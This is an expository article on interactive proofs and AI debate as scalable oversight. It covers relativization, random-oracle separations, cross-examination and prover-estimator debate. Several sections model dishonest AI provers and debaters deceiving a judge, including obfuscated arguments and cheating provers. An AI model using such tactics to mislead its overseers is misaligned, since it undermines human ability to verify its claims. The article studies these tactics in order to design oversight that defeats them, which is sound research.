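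An oracle is a simplified model of a person. Its answer depends only on the question, so fatigue and flattery don't affect it. It normally gives the same answer each time it is asked the same question, although Brown-Cohen and colleagues also study oracles whose answers are partly random.

Suppose a contract has two optional clauses. You decide whether to include the first, and then the other party decides whether to include the second. A lawyer has to approve the result. Let $x$ and $y$ be 1 if the contract includes the first and second clause, and let $h(x,y)$ be 1 if the lawyer approves. You can guarantee approval if

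$$\exists x\,\forall y\;\; h(x,y)=1.$$

Suppose the lawyer approves a contract if and only if it contains exactly one of the two clauses. The claim is then false, because the other party can always copy your choice. It is the same claim as "there is an $x$ different from every $y$", except that the verifier has no formula for $h$ and has to ask the lawyer.

### What does it mean to relativize?

A result relativizes if it remains true when every party can query the same oracle, for any choice of oracle. A superscript denotes the oracle, so $\text{PSPACE}^O$ is the class of problems that a machine with polynomial memory can solve if it can query $O$.

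IP and PSPACE contain the same problems, but they may differ once both are given the same oracle. As Fortnow points out in *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory*, one can attach an oracle only to the machines that solve problems, not to a class of problems. PSPACE is defined by machines with polynomial memory and IP by a verifier talking to a prover, and one of these may be able to solve more problems with the oracle than the other.

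Baker, Gill and Solovay introduced this way of testing proofs in 1975. They found one oracle that makes P and NP equal and another that makes them different. The result of a proof that relativizes would hold with either oracle, so no such proof can settle whether P equals NP. Nearly all the techniques known at the time relativize.

Comparing IP and PSPACE requires a limit on the length of questions. A machine with polynomial memory can run for exponential time, so if questions didn't count towards its memory, it could write exponentially long ones. A polynomial-time verifier couldn't write such questions, so it would be weaker for an uninteresting reason. The results below all limit questions to polynomial length.

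### Why the single-prover proof breaks

Suppose a prover claims that you can guarantee the lawyer's approval. The verifier tries to use the protocol for quantified formulas, working modulo 101.

1. The verifier treats $h$ as a polynomial, although it has no formula for it.
2. The prover sends its polynomials. The verifier checks them against each other and draws the numbers 5 and 3. None of this requires knowing $h$.
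3. The prover is left defending a value for $h(5,3)$. The cheating prover in the earlier example ended up defending 94.
4. The verifier has to find the true value of $h(5,3)$ itself. But it can only ask the lawyer about four contracts, in which $x$ and $y$ are 0 or 1.

The lawyer's opinions about these four contracts don't even determine $h(5,3)$. The polynomial $(x+y-xy)(1-xy)$ matches the lawyer on all four and gives 98 at this point. The simpler polynomial $x+y-2xy$ also matches on all four, but gives $-22$, which is 79 modulo 101.

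The parties could agree to use the polynomial that has degree at most 1 in each variable. There is only one such polynomial for any set of answers:

$$\tilde h(x,y)=h(0,0)(1-x)(1-y)+h(0,1)(1-x)y+h(1,0)x(1-y)+h(1,1)xy.$$

At $x=5$ and $y=3$, this is

$$8\,h(0,0)-12\,h(0,1)-10\,h(1,0)+15\,h(1,1).$$

The verifier can now calculate the value, but it needs all four of the lawyer's answers, because each one determines whether to add a term. That is manageable with two clauses, but with 100 clauses there are $2^{100}$ contracts, and the lawyer's opinion of every one affects the value unless the verifier happens to draw a 0 or a 1. The verifier would have to ask about all of them, and with all those answers it wouldn't need a prover.

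The verifier can't take the prover's word for the value either, since a prover defending 94 will say that the value is 94. Asking for a proof doesn't help. The value is a sum over all the contracts, so the prover could use sum-check, but at the end the verifier would need the value of $\tilde h$ at another random point.

Arithmetization avoids all this when $\varphi$ is a written formula, but the lawyer has no ANDs, ORs and NOTs to replace.

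### Can any other single-prover protocol work?

When one single-prover protocol fails for an oracle, a better one may not exist. Sipser and Fortnow (1988), in *Are there interactive protocols for co-NP languages?*, had already constructed an oracle for which some problems in co-NP have no interactive proof. Co-NP contains the problems whose "no" answers have short certificates, such as whether a map has no Hamiltonian tour. Since co-NP lies within PSPACE for every oracle, their oracle also leaves some PSPACE problems without a single-prover interactive proof.

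Fortnow and Sipser also conjectured that some co-NP problems have no interactive proofs even without an oracle. Fortnow helped refute this conjecture in 1989. The oracle result still stands, and it means that the proof of IP = PSPACE can't relativize.

Chang, Chor and colleagues (1992) proved in *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* that if a coin toss decides an oracle's yes-or-no answer to every possible question, IP differs from PSPACE with probability 1. So the difference doesn't depend on one carefully built oracle.

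Their proof uses the problem of deciding whether the oracle answers yes to an odd number of questions of a given length. For contracts with 100 optional clauses, this means deciding whether the lawyer would approve an odd number of the $2^{100}$ possible contracts. A machine with polynomial memory can do this by going through the contracts one at a time and keeping a single bit that records whether the number approved so far is odd.

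Suppose a verifier claims to be able to check the answer while asking the lawyer at most a million questions.

1. Some contract has less than a one in $10^{24}$ chance of being among those questions, because there are about $10^{30}$ contracts.
2. Suppose the true number of approved contracts is odd. An honest prover must then convince the verifier with probability above 2/3.
3. Now imagine a second lawyer who disagrees with the first about that one contract and agrees about all the others. For this lawyer, the number is even.
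4. A cheating prover can behave exactly as the honest one did with the first lawyer. The verifier notices a difference only if it asks about that one contract, so it still accepts with probability of practically 2/3.
5. Soundness requires it to accept with probability below 1/3, so it fails for at least one of the two lawyers.

A more intelligent prover would not help here. Even if it knows the lawyer's opinion of every contract, it cannot show the verifier that it isn't describing the other lawyer.

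Chang and colleagues extend the argument from one bad pair of lawyers to almost all oracles by grouping the possible oracles into such pairs. For questions of any sufficiently large length, a given verifier fails on at least a third of random oracles. They then take a sequence of increasing lengths, spaced so far apart that what happens at one length doesn't affect the next. The verifier has at most a 2/3 chance of being right at each length, so its chance of being right at ten lengths is below 2%, and its chance of being right at all of them is zero. There are infinitely many possible verifiers, but they can be listed one after another, and the zero probabilities in such a list add up to zero, so with probability 1 every verifier fails.

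Chang and colleagues also prove this for co-NP, where the prover has to show that something never happens. Suppose some of the possible contracts are divided into $2^{50}$ blocks of 50, and the prover claims that there is no block in which the lawyer approves every contract. If the lawyer's answers are random, the chance that this claim is true is about 37%. Changing the lawyer's answers within a single block is enough to make a true claim false, and the verifier has almost certainly not looked at that block.

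In a debate, Bob could refute the false claim with one statement naming the block, and the judge would then ask the lawyer about its 50 contracts. So for almost every oracle, one statement from an opponent lets the judge settle some questions that no polynomial-length conversation with a single prover can settle.

### Why the quantifier game survives

The debate about a quantified formula works with an oracle because the debaters only choose bits. In the example with two clauses, Alice claims that you can guarantee approval, then chooses $x$. Bob copies her bit. The judge shows the resulting contract to the lawyer, who rejects it, so Bob wins after one human judgement.

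The proof that the correct side can win doesn't depend on what $\varphi$ contains, so it still holds when the final check is a question to a lawyer.

We also need formulas of this kind to cover all of PSPACE when machines can consult the oracle. Fortnow states that if quantified formulas can contain terms such as "the oracle answers yes to $x_1x_2\ldots x_k$", then deciding them is as hard as any problem in $\text{PSPACE}^O$. Translating a problem into such a formula doesn't require querying the oracle.

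Halving a disputed computation also works. If the last disputed step is a question to the oracle, the judge reads the question and asks the oracle. The earlier debate about whether an odd number of eleven bits are 1 therefore works for the contracts too. It takes 100 rounds and ends with one contract for the lawyer to judge. The two lawyers who defeated the single-prover verifier disagree about one contract, and Bob leads the judge to that contract.

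Russell and Sundaram (1993), in *The Relativized Relationship between Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems, IP and PSPACE*, compared several kinds of debate in the presence of oracles. For every oracle, debates with a judge who reads everything and uses no randomness settle exactly the problems in PSPACE. If the second debater plays at random, with the usual gap between true and false claims, debates settle exactly the problems in IP, again for every oracle. So the problems that a single prover can no longer settle when an oracle is present are exactly those that debates can settle only if the second debater chooses its moves instead of making them at random. The gap matters because Papadimitriou's games against nature, which allow a tiny gap, also reach PSPACE for every oracle, as Chang and colleagues show.

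Russell and Sundaram found that debate also loses power if the judge reads too little of it. Without an oracle, the judge needs to read only a constant number of bits, thanks to a code that uses the same kind of algebra as the single-prover protocol. With a random oracle, a judge limited to reading a fixed power of $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$ bits, can't even decide every problem in NP.

To see why, suppose the judge may read only 100 bits, but describing a contract takes 10,000. Alice claims that there is a contract the lawyer would approve, and she knows which one. The 100 bits have only $2^{100}$ possible values, too few to distinguish among the $2^{10{,}000}$ contracts, so Alice can't tell the judge which contract to show the lawyer.

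| Protocol | Without an oracle | With a random oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, with a judge who reads everything | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| Debate, with a judge who reads at most a fixed power of $n$ bits | PSPACE | Less than PSPACE |
| Single prover | PSPACE | Less than PSPACE |

With a random oracle, neither of the two weaker protocols can solve every problem the other can. A single prover can send its judge a certificate that is too long for the judge in the second row to read. The opponent in the second row can point out exceptions that a single prover would hide.

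### What if the oracle could answer at other numbers?

The only thing the single-prover protocol needs that the lawyer can't provide is the value of a polynomial at numbers other than 0 and 1. In *Algebrization*, Aaronson and Wigderson asked what happens if the verifier can get those values. They extend the oracle to a polynomial that has low degree in every variable and agrees with the original answers on bits. They say a result algebrizes if it holds for every oracle once the verifier can query such an extension.

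IP = PSPACE algebrizes. Aaronson and Wigderson note that the verifier uses its description of the formula only at the end, to check the prover's last value, so the conversation up to that point stays the same when an oracle replaces that description. In the example with two clauses, the verifier would query the extended oracle for $\tilde h(5,3)$, get 79 and reject the cheating prover's 94.

The verifier can query the polynomial extension, but the computation that the prover makes claims about can query only the original oracle. Aaronson and Wigderson say they don't know how to prove the theorem if that computation can query the polynomial too. Fortnow had earlier proved a version in which the verifier and the computation have the same oracle. He extends an oracle to a polynomial, treats the polynomial's values as new yes-or-no answers, extends those in turn, and so on.

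It is hard to imagine a person answering such questions. Aaronson and Wigderson report an observation by Juma and colleagues that a single question is enough to find the total number of yes answers if the oracle's extension has degree at most 1 in each variable. The question sets every variable to 1/2, and multiplying the answer by $2^n$ gives the total. In the example with two clauses, $x+y-2xy$ is 1/2 at this point, so the total is $4 \times 1/2 = 2$, the number of contracts the lawyer approves.

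With 100 clauses and a large enough prime, one such question would show how many of the $2^{100}$ contracts the lawyer approves, and so whether that number is odd. To answer it, the lawyer would have to judge every contract and count the approvals. A real lawyer could make up numbers for contracts with "half a clause", but they would be very unlikely to fit a low-degree polynomial, and the protocol needs them to.

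A computer can calculate the extension of a database because it has all the entries, but there is no table of a person's answers from which to calculate one.

### Do safety results have to relativize?

Chen and colleagues quote a rule proposed in 2025 by the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), that an interactive proof result must relativize to be relevant to AI safety. The reasoning is that people resemble oracles, because we can ask them questions but can't write them out as circuits or ask them about points in a finite field. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) give another reason in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*. We don't know what abilities future AI systems will have, and a result that holds for every oracle doesn't depend on them.

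By this rule, reaching PSPACE takes two competing debaters instead of one prover. The AISI team makes a similar comparison for NEXP, a larger class whose "yes" answers have certificates that may be exponentially long. Without oracles, two provers can prove everything in NEXP even if they work together to deceive the verifier, as long as they can't communicate during the questioning. This theorem also relies on polynomials, and Chang and colleagues show that it fails for almost all oracles. The version that relativizes uses two competing debaters and cross-examination, in which a debater questions separate copies of its opponent that can't see one another's answers. The copies must give consistent answers, so the opponent is effectively committed to one enormous certificate, and the judge sees only a small part of it. This version requires a stronger assumption about the AIs, because the debaters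 must compete and play well, whereas the two provers may collude.

The AISI team calls its rule a heuristic, partly because it has no exact definition of a result that doesn't relativize. The rule applies only when the verifier must rely on something as messy as human judgement. A claim about the number of primes below a million needs no human opinion, so a single prover can prove it with polynomials. Guan and colleagues mention work by Amit and others on models that learn to give an answer with an interactive proof that it is correct, for computations that already have such proofs. The AISI team would welcome an application that broke the rule, since methods that don't relativize are often more powerful.

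Another reason not to read the rule too strictly is that the theorem of Chang and colleagues concerns oracles whose answers have no pattern and questions whose answer can change with a single judgement. Fortnow argues against inferring anything about the world without oracles from results about random ones, because a random oracle contains a great deal of information that a specially designed problem can exploit. People's judgements do have patterns, and few practical questions depend on whether a lawyer would approve an odd number of contracts. The theorem rules out a single-prover protocol that works for every possible person and every question in PSPACE, but it doesn't rule out protocols that assume more about the person or the question. Chen and colleagues have built such protocols, as have Guan and colleagues.

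Relativizing isn't enough to make a protocol safe either, as the AISI team points out. Giving everyone the same oracle accounts for the limits of human judgement, but not for the limits of the machines. Modelling both requires a second oracle that represents the machines' own intuition. In the theorem about debate, Bob has unlimited computing power and can consult the lawyer's opinions as often as he likes, so he always finds a contract that refutes a false claim. Suppose Alice says that the lawyer would approve all $2^{100}$ contracts, but the lawyer would reject exactly one. A real Bob might correctly predict the lawyer's verdict on any contract he looks at and still never find the one the lawyer would reject.

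## How much work must the judge and the honest side do?

If a computation is feasible to run, an honest debater or prover can defend its result in polynomial time, and the checker can do much less work than running the computation. Researchers have proved versions of this for both models. The models differ more when the honest side can't find the argument it needs. A single prover then fails to prove a true claim, while a debater may lose to a false argument whose flaw it can't find.

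### Why the first protocols were so expensive

Both PSPACE theorems allow the honest side unlimited computation time. A prover defending a formula with 100 variables may have to add up $2^{100}$ terms, which is unsurprising for a PSPACE-complete problem.

The early single-prover protocols also require a lot of work from the honest prover on easy problems. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2017), in *Delegating Computation*, point out that the honest provers in these protocols need more than polynomial time even for computations that use very little memory. For example, a machine whose configurations take only 20 bits can run for at most about a million steps without repeating a configuration, and a real computer can do that in a fraction of a second. The halving formula for this run has about $20^2 = 400$ bits, so a prover that goes through every assignment must add about $2^{400}$ terms.

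In a doubly-efficient protocol, the honest prover needs only polynomial time and the verifier needs much less. The verifier could solve the problem by itself, so the protocol is useful only if checking the answer takes much less work than computing it. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a project in which volunteers' computers scan radio-telescope data for signs of extraterrestrial life. If a volunteer reports finding nothing, the project needs to check this without repeating the scan.

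### A single prover with limited computing power

Goldwasser and colleagues write the computation as a circuit, a network of simple gates arranged in layers, with each layer taking its inputs from the one below. The values of the gates in a layer define a polynomial, just as the lawyer's answers did in the contract example.

1. The prover states the circuit's output, which is a claim about the top layer's polynomial.
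2. The verifier and prover use sum-check to turn this into claims about the next layer's polynomial at two random points.
3. They merge the two claims into one, as in the permanent protocol.
4. They continue down to the input, whose polynomial the verifier evaluates itself.

The honest prover can do this in time polynomial in the circuit's size, because each sum runs over pairs of gates that it has already evaluated. The verifier's time is roughly the input length times a power of the number of layers and a power of the logarithm of the circuit's size.

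How much work the verifier saves therefore depends on how much of the computation could run in parallel. Comparing every pair in a list of a million records takes about 500 billion comparisons, but a circuit can make them all at once and combine the results in about 40 layers. If each of a computation's million steps needs the result of the one before, the circuit has about a million layers and the verifier saves nothing. The circuit's wiring must also have a short description, since reading all of it would take the verifier as long as running the computation.

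Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum later found a protocol whose verification time depends on memory instead of the number of layers. For a computation with $T$ steps and $S$ bits of memory, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the verifier's time as about $S^2$ times a power of $\log T$. They noted in 2023 that nobody knew whether $S^2$ could be reduced to $S$. With a million steps and 10,000 bits of memory, $S^2$ is 100 million, so the verifier would finish sooner by running the computation itself. The protocol saves the verifier work only if the memory is well below the square root of the number of steps.

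### Two debaters with limited computing power

According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues' analysis, settling the same computation by halving it takes the honest debater time proportional to $T \log T$ and the judge time proportional to $S \log T$.

An honest Alice runs the computation once and keeps a record. An honest Bob reruns the disputed stretch in each round. Since the stretch halves every time, he runs at most about $2T$ steps in total. The factor $\log T$ in their work comes from keeping track of the machine's position in its memory.

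For a computation that takes a million steps and uses 10,000 bits of memory, the judge reads 20 configurations, or 200,000 bits, and checks one step. The judge asks a person at most one question, however many human judgements the computation involves.

Halving still makes the judge read whole configurations. Cross-examination avoids this:

1. Alice writes a transcript that records what the machine wrote at each of the $T$ steps.
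2. Bob names a step that he claims is wrong, and the earlier entries on which it depends.
3. The judge reads only those entries and checks the step.

The judge's time is now proportional to $\ell \log T$, where $\ell$ is the length of a question to a person, and no longer depends on $S$. For a million steps and 1,000-bit questions, $\ell \log T$ is about 20,000. The honest debaters still need only about $T \log T$ time.

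Alice doesn't have to hand over the transcript, because the judge can ask separate copies of her for the entries. If a single copy supplied them all after hearing Bob's objection, it could invent earlier entries that made the disputed step look right. A copy that doesn't know which step is in dispute can't do this. If Alice is a language model, the judge can create such a copy by removing the earlier messages from her context.

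Cross-examination also works if Alice has to find a solution as well as defend it. For example, she might propose a plan, and the debate would then be about the computation that checks it. The honest debaters are efficient once they have the plan, but the theorem doesn't bound the work needed to find one.

### What if people disagree?

Two experts may disagree about whether a study has a serious flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues model such disagreement with an oracle that answers "yes" with some probability. As with the simulated coin tosses, the debaters generate the answers together, so that neither controls them.

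1. Alice states the probability that the next entry in the transcript is 1.
2. Alice and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1, without seeing the other's. They add the two and keep only the part after the decimal point.
3. The entry is 1 if the result is no greater than Alice's probability, and 0 otherwise.
4. If Bob thinks that Alice's probability is wrong, he stops the debate. The judge then collects many answers to that question and compares the share of 1s with Alice's figure.
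5. If Bob never stops the debate, the last entry decides it.

The result of step 2 is uniformly random if at least one debater chose its number honestly.

Suppose Alice is reviewing the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out a study and says that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, the judge asks a group of raters, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%.

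The judge can't detect very small errors in Alice's probabilities, and these errors can add up over a long computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume a Lipschitz condition, which limits how much the computation magnifies such errors. A computation is $K$-Lipschitz if changing the probability of each human answer by up to $\delta$ changes the probability of the final answer by less than $K\delta$.

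Suppose a contract is acceptable only if each of its 1,000 passages is. The contract passes if people are certain to approve every passage, but only 37% of the time if each passage has an independent 99.9% chance of approval. Here $K$ is about 1,000. If the final answer were instead the verdict on one passage chosen at random, the same drop in approval would lower the contract's chance of passing by only 0.1 percentage points, and $K$ would be about 1.

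The number of human answers the judge needs grows with $K^2$, because measuring a probability to within about $1/K$ takes about $K^2$ samples. For the contract with 1,000 passages, that is a million answers, far more than the 1,000 needed to ask about each passage once. The protocol saves work only if $K$ is well below $\sqrt{T}$.

The number of answers doesn't grow with $T$ if $K$ stays fixed. But with $K=1$, the constants in the published protocol give about 20 million answers to a single question, though a tighter analysis could presumably lower this. The debater with the right answer wins at least 60% of the time, so the judge also has to repeat the debate to be confident.

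| Protocol | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Human answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | $T\log T$ | $S\log T$ | Constant |
| Cross-examination | $T\log T$ | $\ell\log T$ | Constant |
| Cross-examination, uncertain answers | $K^2\,T\log T$ | $K^2+\ell\log T$ | $K^2$ |

The table leaves out constant factors.

### How few bits can the judge read?

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's effort on a problem by its debate query complexity, which is the smallest number of bits the judge must read, from the question and the debate together, to be sure of picking the right side. The debate itself can be much longer.

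Their main theorem is that, for questions of length $n$, a judge who reads on the order of $\log n$ bits of the debate can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE with a polynomial-length hint that may depend on $n$ but not on the question itself. So if a debate of polynomial length can settle a problem at all, the judge needs to read hardly any of it.

The proof applies cross-examination to the judge's own work. Suppose an ordinary judge would check the debate with a circuit of $m$ gates.

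1. Alice and Bob hold the original debate.
2. Alice then writes down the value of every gate in the judge's circuit.
3. Bob names a gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs, or points out that the circuit's output favours him.
4. The new judge reads the gate's number, its value and the values of its two inputs.

The gate's number takes $\log_2 m$ bits, and the values take three more. For a circuit with about a million gates, the judge reads 23 bits.

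No judge can do much better. A judge who reads $k$ bits, choosing each according to the ones before, can look at fewer than $2^k$ different places across all possible debates. If the answer can depend on any bit of a million-bit question, the judge must read at least 20 bits. Tossing coins could reduce this by only about three bits, even if the judge may be wrong a third of the time. In the earlier debates where a judge with coins reads only a constant number of bits, that number counts only bits of the debate. The judge also reads the whole question, so those debates don't contradict this limit.

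Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that for a million-bit question, the judge needs to read only around 20 bits, however complex the problem. That figure leaves out the constant factor in their theorem. If the original judge's circuit has $n^3$ gates, the judge in their construction reads about 63 bits, which is still very little.

Proving that a problem in P needs noticeably more than the minimum number of bits would be a major result. If one needed $\log_2 n + 6$ bits, every circuit for it would have at least $8n$ gates. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the best proven lower bound for any explicit problem is about $5n$ gates.

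The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge follows a known circuit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how many bits the judge must read when the debaters are weaker or when the answer depends on human values. A person can't judge a passage of a contract from 23 bits, so the length of the passage also matters when the judge is human.

### Measured costs for a single prover

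Interactive proofs have been implemented. In 2012, Cormode, Mitzenmacher and Thaler built the first working system based on the layer-by-layer protocol, according to Goldwasser and colleagues. A later program handles quantified Boolean formulas.

In *Making IP = PSPACE Practical* (2023), Couillard, Czerner and colleagues argue that nobody used the classic protocols because their provers try every assignment. Practical solvers avoid this with compact representations such as the binary decision diagram, a network of yes-or-no branches that stores a formula's truth table and reuses any parts that repeat. Couillard and colleagues found that the diagrams a solver builds already encode the polynomials the prover needs, so the only extra work is evaluating those polynomials at the verifier's random numbers.

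Couillard and colleagues built a solver on this idea, called blic, and tested it on 172 false formulas from a 2022 solver competition, with a limit of ten minutes each. It solved 96, while three existing solvers solved 98, 91 and 87. They put the overhead of running the prover at about 2.8 times the time needed to solve the formula. The chance of accepting a wrong answer was at most about one in 800 million.

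They also tried formulas that encode a game of placing dominoes. These are their results for the true formulas:

| Size of the game | Solving and proving | Verifier's time | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03 s | 0.01 s | 1.2 MiB |
| 20 | 0.54 s | 0.07 s | 11.6 MiB |
| 40 | 25.2 s | 0.95 s | 132 MiB |

As the game gets larger, the verifier goes from being about 3 times faster than the prover to about 27 times faster. For the largest game, a different solver that writes out a complete proof took 81 minutes, and checking its 7.3 GiB proof took another 86. These times are long partly because that solver and its checker are written in Python.

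The problem is still hard even with an efficient prover. Solvers of this kind do badly on formulas with many variables, and the diagrams can grow exponentially large. Couillard and colleagues show only that if such a solver can find the answer, it can also prove it with modest extra computation.

### Obfuscated arguments

A debate between computationally limited AIs can go wrong when the honest debater knows that an argument is false but can't find the mistake. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Barnes described it in 2020, after it came up in experiments.

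*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) gives an example with prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number $x$ is prime, but it is the product of two different 300-digit primes. She argues that no whole number from 2 to $\sqrt{x}$ divides $x$. She splits this range into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob has to choose an interval, which Alice then splits into ten more.

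Bob can use a fast test to find out that $x$ is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. Only one number in Alice's range divides $x$, and finding it is so hard that RSA, a widely used encryption system, depends on nobody being able to do it. If Bob guesses, he has a 10% chance of choosing the right interval in each round, so his chance of reaching the factor after about 300 rounds is about one in $10^{300}$.

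Alice doesn't know where the factor is either. Her argument takes her almost no work, but to refute it, Bob would have to solve a problem that is infeasible for both of them. In this example, the judge could run the fast test. If a question has no such test, the judge sees only that Bob failed to refute Alice.

The cross-examination protocol avoids the problem by requiring Alice to defend a computation of feasible length, which Bob can rerun to find the wrong step. This rules out arguments that rest on $10^{300}$ divisions. The disadvantage is that every argument must exist in full detail, even though the judge reads only a tiny part of it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras compare this to requiring a programmer to document how and why every piece of a program works, thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

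### Why a single prover cannot exploit this

Suppose a single prover makes the same false claim about $x$. It has to convince the verifier that $x$ has 0 factors in the range, when it has 1. The verifier can use sum-check, since "this number divides $x$" can be written as a formula. Whatever the prover sends, the verifier will almost certainly catch the lie by using random numbers, and nobody has to find the factor.

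An honest prover has a harder time, because proving that $x$ is prime in this way would involve sums over about $10^{300}$ numbers. If it can't compute them, it will fail, so the protocol loses completeness but not soundness when the prover's computing power is limited.

Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a version of their protocol in which the verifier sends one challenge and the prover sends one reply. It relies on cryptography and is only computationally sound, so it lacks this advantage.

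### Prover-estimator debate

In prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues deal with obfuscated arguments by requiring Bob only to estimate how likely each part of Alice's argument is to be true, rather than to say where it fails. Alice has to find a mistake in his estimates.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states the probability that the right answer is "yes".
2. Alice breaks the question into smaller claims, and says whether Bob's last estimate was too high, too low or about right.
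3. Bob estimates the probability of each smaller claim. A trusted source of randomness marks each claim true or false according to his estimates.
4. The judge works out what these results imply for the larger question and compares this with Bob's earlier estimate. Alice gains if the difference is in the direction she predicted and loses if it is in the opposite direction.
5. Alice picks one of the smaller claims, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 for it.
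6. In the last round, the judge compares Bob's estimate with a human judgement.

Alice also receives a small reward at the start if her answer matches a random draw based on Bob's first estimate, and the game is still zero-sum.

In the example with the 600-digit number, Bob can say that $x$ is certainly not prime and give the first of the ten intervals a 10% chance of containing the factor. Suppose Alice says that 10% is too high, and that the debate could end there with the truth. If the factor is elsewhere, she gains 0.1. If it is in that interval, she loses 0.9. Since she can't tell which is the case, her average gain is

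$$0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.$$

Her obfuscated argument no longer helps her, because she would need to know where the factor is to profit from Bob's uncertainty.

Bob's estimates must also be consistent with each other. If he gave each interval an independent 10% chance, the random draws would show no factor 35% of the time, although he has said that $x$ is certainly not prime. Alice could exploit this contradiction, so Bob takes the draws for earlier intervals into account when he estimates the later ones.

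### When can an honest prover win?

A dishonest Bob can use small doubts to defeat a correct argument. Suppose Alice truthfully claims that all 100 passages of a report are correct. Bob gives this claim only a 37% chance of being true, and gives each passage a 99% chance of being correct. His estimates are consistent, because $0.99^{100}$ is about 0.37. Whichever passage Alice picks, she can show only that Bob was wrong by one percentage point, although his estimate for the whole report was wrong by 63 percentage points.

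Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that the honest argument is stable. An argument is $(\epsilon,\rho)$-stable if changing the probability of each smaller claim by less than $\epsilon$ changes the probability of the conclusion by less than $\rho\epsilon$. Their main theorem uses $\rho=1/2$, so the uncertainty in the conclusion must be at most half the uncertainty in the smaller claims.

An argument that fails if any one step fails isn't stable. If a conclusion needs all 11 of its supporting studies to be right, lowering each study's probability of being right from 100% to 99% lowers the conclusion's probability to about 90%. If it needs only a majority of them to be right, the same change leaves less than a one-in-a-billion chance that the conclusion fails.

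Stability matters only for an honest Alice. If her argument is stable and she can correctly answer every smaller claim that might come up, she earns a reward of at least $(1-\epsilon)/n$ on average, whatever Bob does. Later rounds have larger rewards, so when Bob's false estimates conflict with each other or with a human judgement, she gains more than she lost earlier.

Whether or not Alice's strategy is stable, Bob also has a strategy that limits her average reward to roughly the share of questions she answers correctly, divided by $n$. Alice therefore does best by answering correctly. If she commits to her best strategy and Bob then plays his best response, her answers are right with probability above $1-4\epsilon$, or 96% for $\epsilon=0.01$, provided that suitable honest arguments exist. These guarantees are averages over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular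 one.

Trainers can also use Alice's average reward to check the training. If the reward stays below the level an honest Alice should reach, they know something has gone wrong, but they can't tell from the reward whether she is lying or just lacks stable arguments.

Under the theorem, Bob needs only modestly more computing power than Alice as questions get longer. But his work also includes a large fixed factor of $2^{2q}$, where $q$ is the number of smaller claims in each round, so each additional claim roughly quadruples his work. If the full argument has length $n^2$ and $\epsilon$ is 0.1, $q$ is 12,800, up to a constant factor, which would require more work than any computer could do. A trained Bob might need to do far less work, but the theorem doesn't show this.

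Finding this Bob is also a problem. The proof constructs his estimates by repeatedly correcting them against the true answers, which would take exponential computing power to obtain. It shows that a good Bob exists, but training would have to find him.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest making arguments stable by gathering several independent pieces of evidence for each human judgement and going with the majority. The protocol can't check that the evidence is independent. If most of the studies behind a claim rely on the same faulty data set, the majority can be wrong, and an argument that meets the stability condition can lead the judge to a false conclusion.

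## Can one prover suffice when human judgement is involved?

One prover can suffice if a small share of wrong judgements can't change the result, or if the judgements follow a polynomial that the verifier can evaluate at any number. Chen and colleagues prove both results in *How to Avoid Debate*. If a single judgement can decide the outcome, as when one misplaced comma makes a contract unacceptable, spot-checking a single prover saves almost no human work, while a debate still saves nearly all of it.

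### Why one prover can't help with every task

The theorem of Chang and colleagues concerned questions about enormous numbers of judgements, such as whether a lawyer would approve an odd number of $2^{100}$ contracts. Practical tasks involve far fewer judgements, and an AI could predict all of them. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2025) showed that a single prover can fail to help even then. ("ROM" stands for the random oracle model, in which the oracle's answers are random.) Some computations make $t$ queries to the oracle, and no single-prover protocol lets the verifier check them with a number of queries that grows more slowly than $t$.

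Suppose again that two lawyers disagree about one passage, this time in a contract with 10,000 passages that is acceptable only if the lawyer approves all of them. The first lawyer approves every passage, while the second rejects one, chosen at random. With the second lawyer, a cheating prover can run the honest prover's program but change the one rejection into an approval. It then sends exactly the messages the honest prover would send with the first lawyer. A verifier that asks the lawyer about 200 passages has a 2% chance of finding the rejected one. The verifier must accept the honest prover with probability above 2/3 and the cheating prover with probability below 1/3, so it would have to ask about at least a third of the passages.

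The cheat needs no more computing power than an honest prover. Barbara and colleagues therefore also rule out protocols that are sound only against polynomial-time provers, so cryptography can't get around the limit. However, their theorem is about oracles with random answers, and it doesn't rule out protocols that rely on regularity in the computation or in the oracle. Chen and colleagues try one protocol that relies on regularity in the computation and one that relies on regularity in the oracle.

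### Robust computations

A computation is $\varepsilon$-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the oracle's answers are wrong. Suppose a company asks an AI whether most of its 10,000 customer reviews are favourable, where human judgement decides what counts as favourable, and only 4,900 are. A prover that claims a majority has to report at least 5,001, so at least 101 of its answers must be false. The computation is 1%-robust in this case, because 100 wrong answers can't change the result. If 4,990 reviews were favourable, 11 false answers could change it.

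Robustness is a stronger requirement when later questions depend on earlier answers. Suppose someone first decides whether a document is a lease, and the next 500 questions depend on that decision. If the decision is wrong, all 500 questions may be irrelevant, even if the person answers each one correctly. Chen and colleagues count this as a single wrong answer, so a robust computation has to tolerate it.

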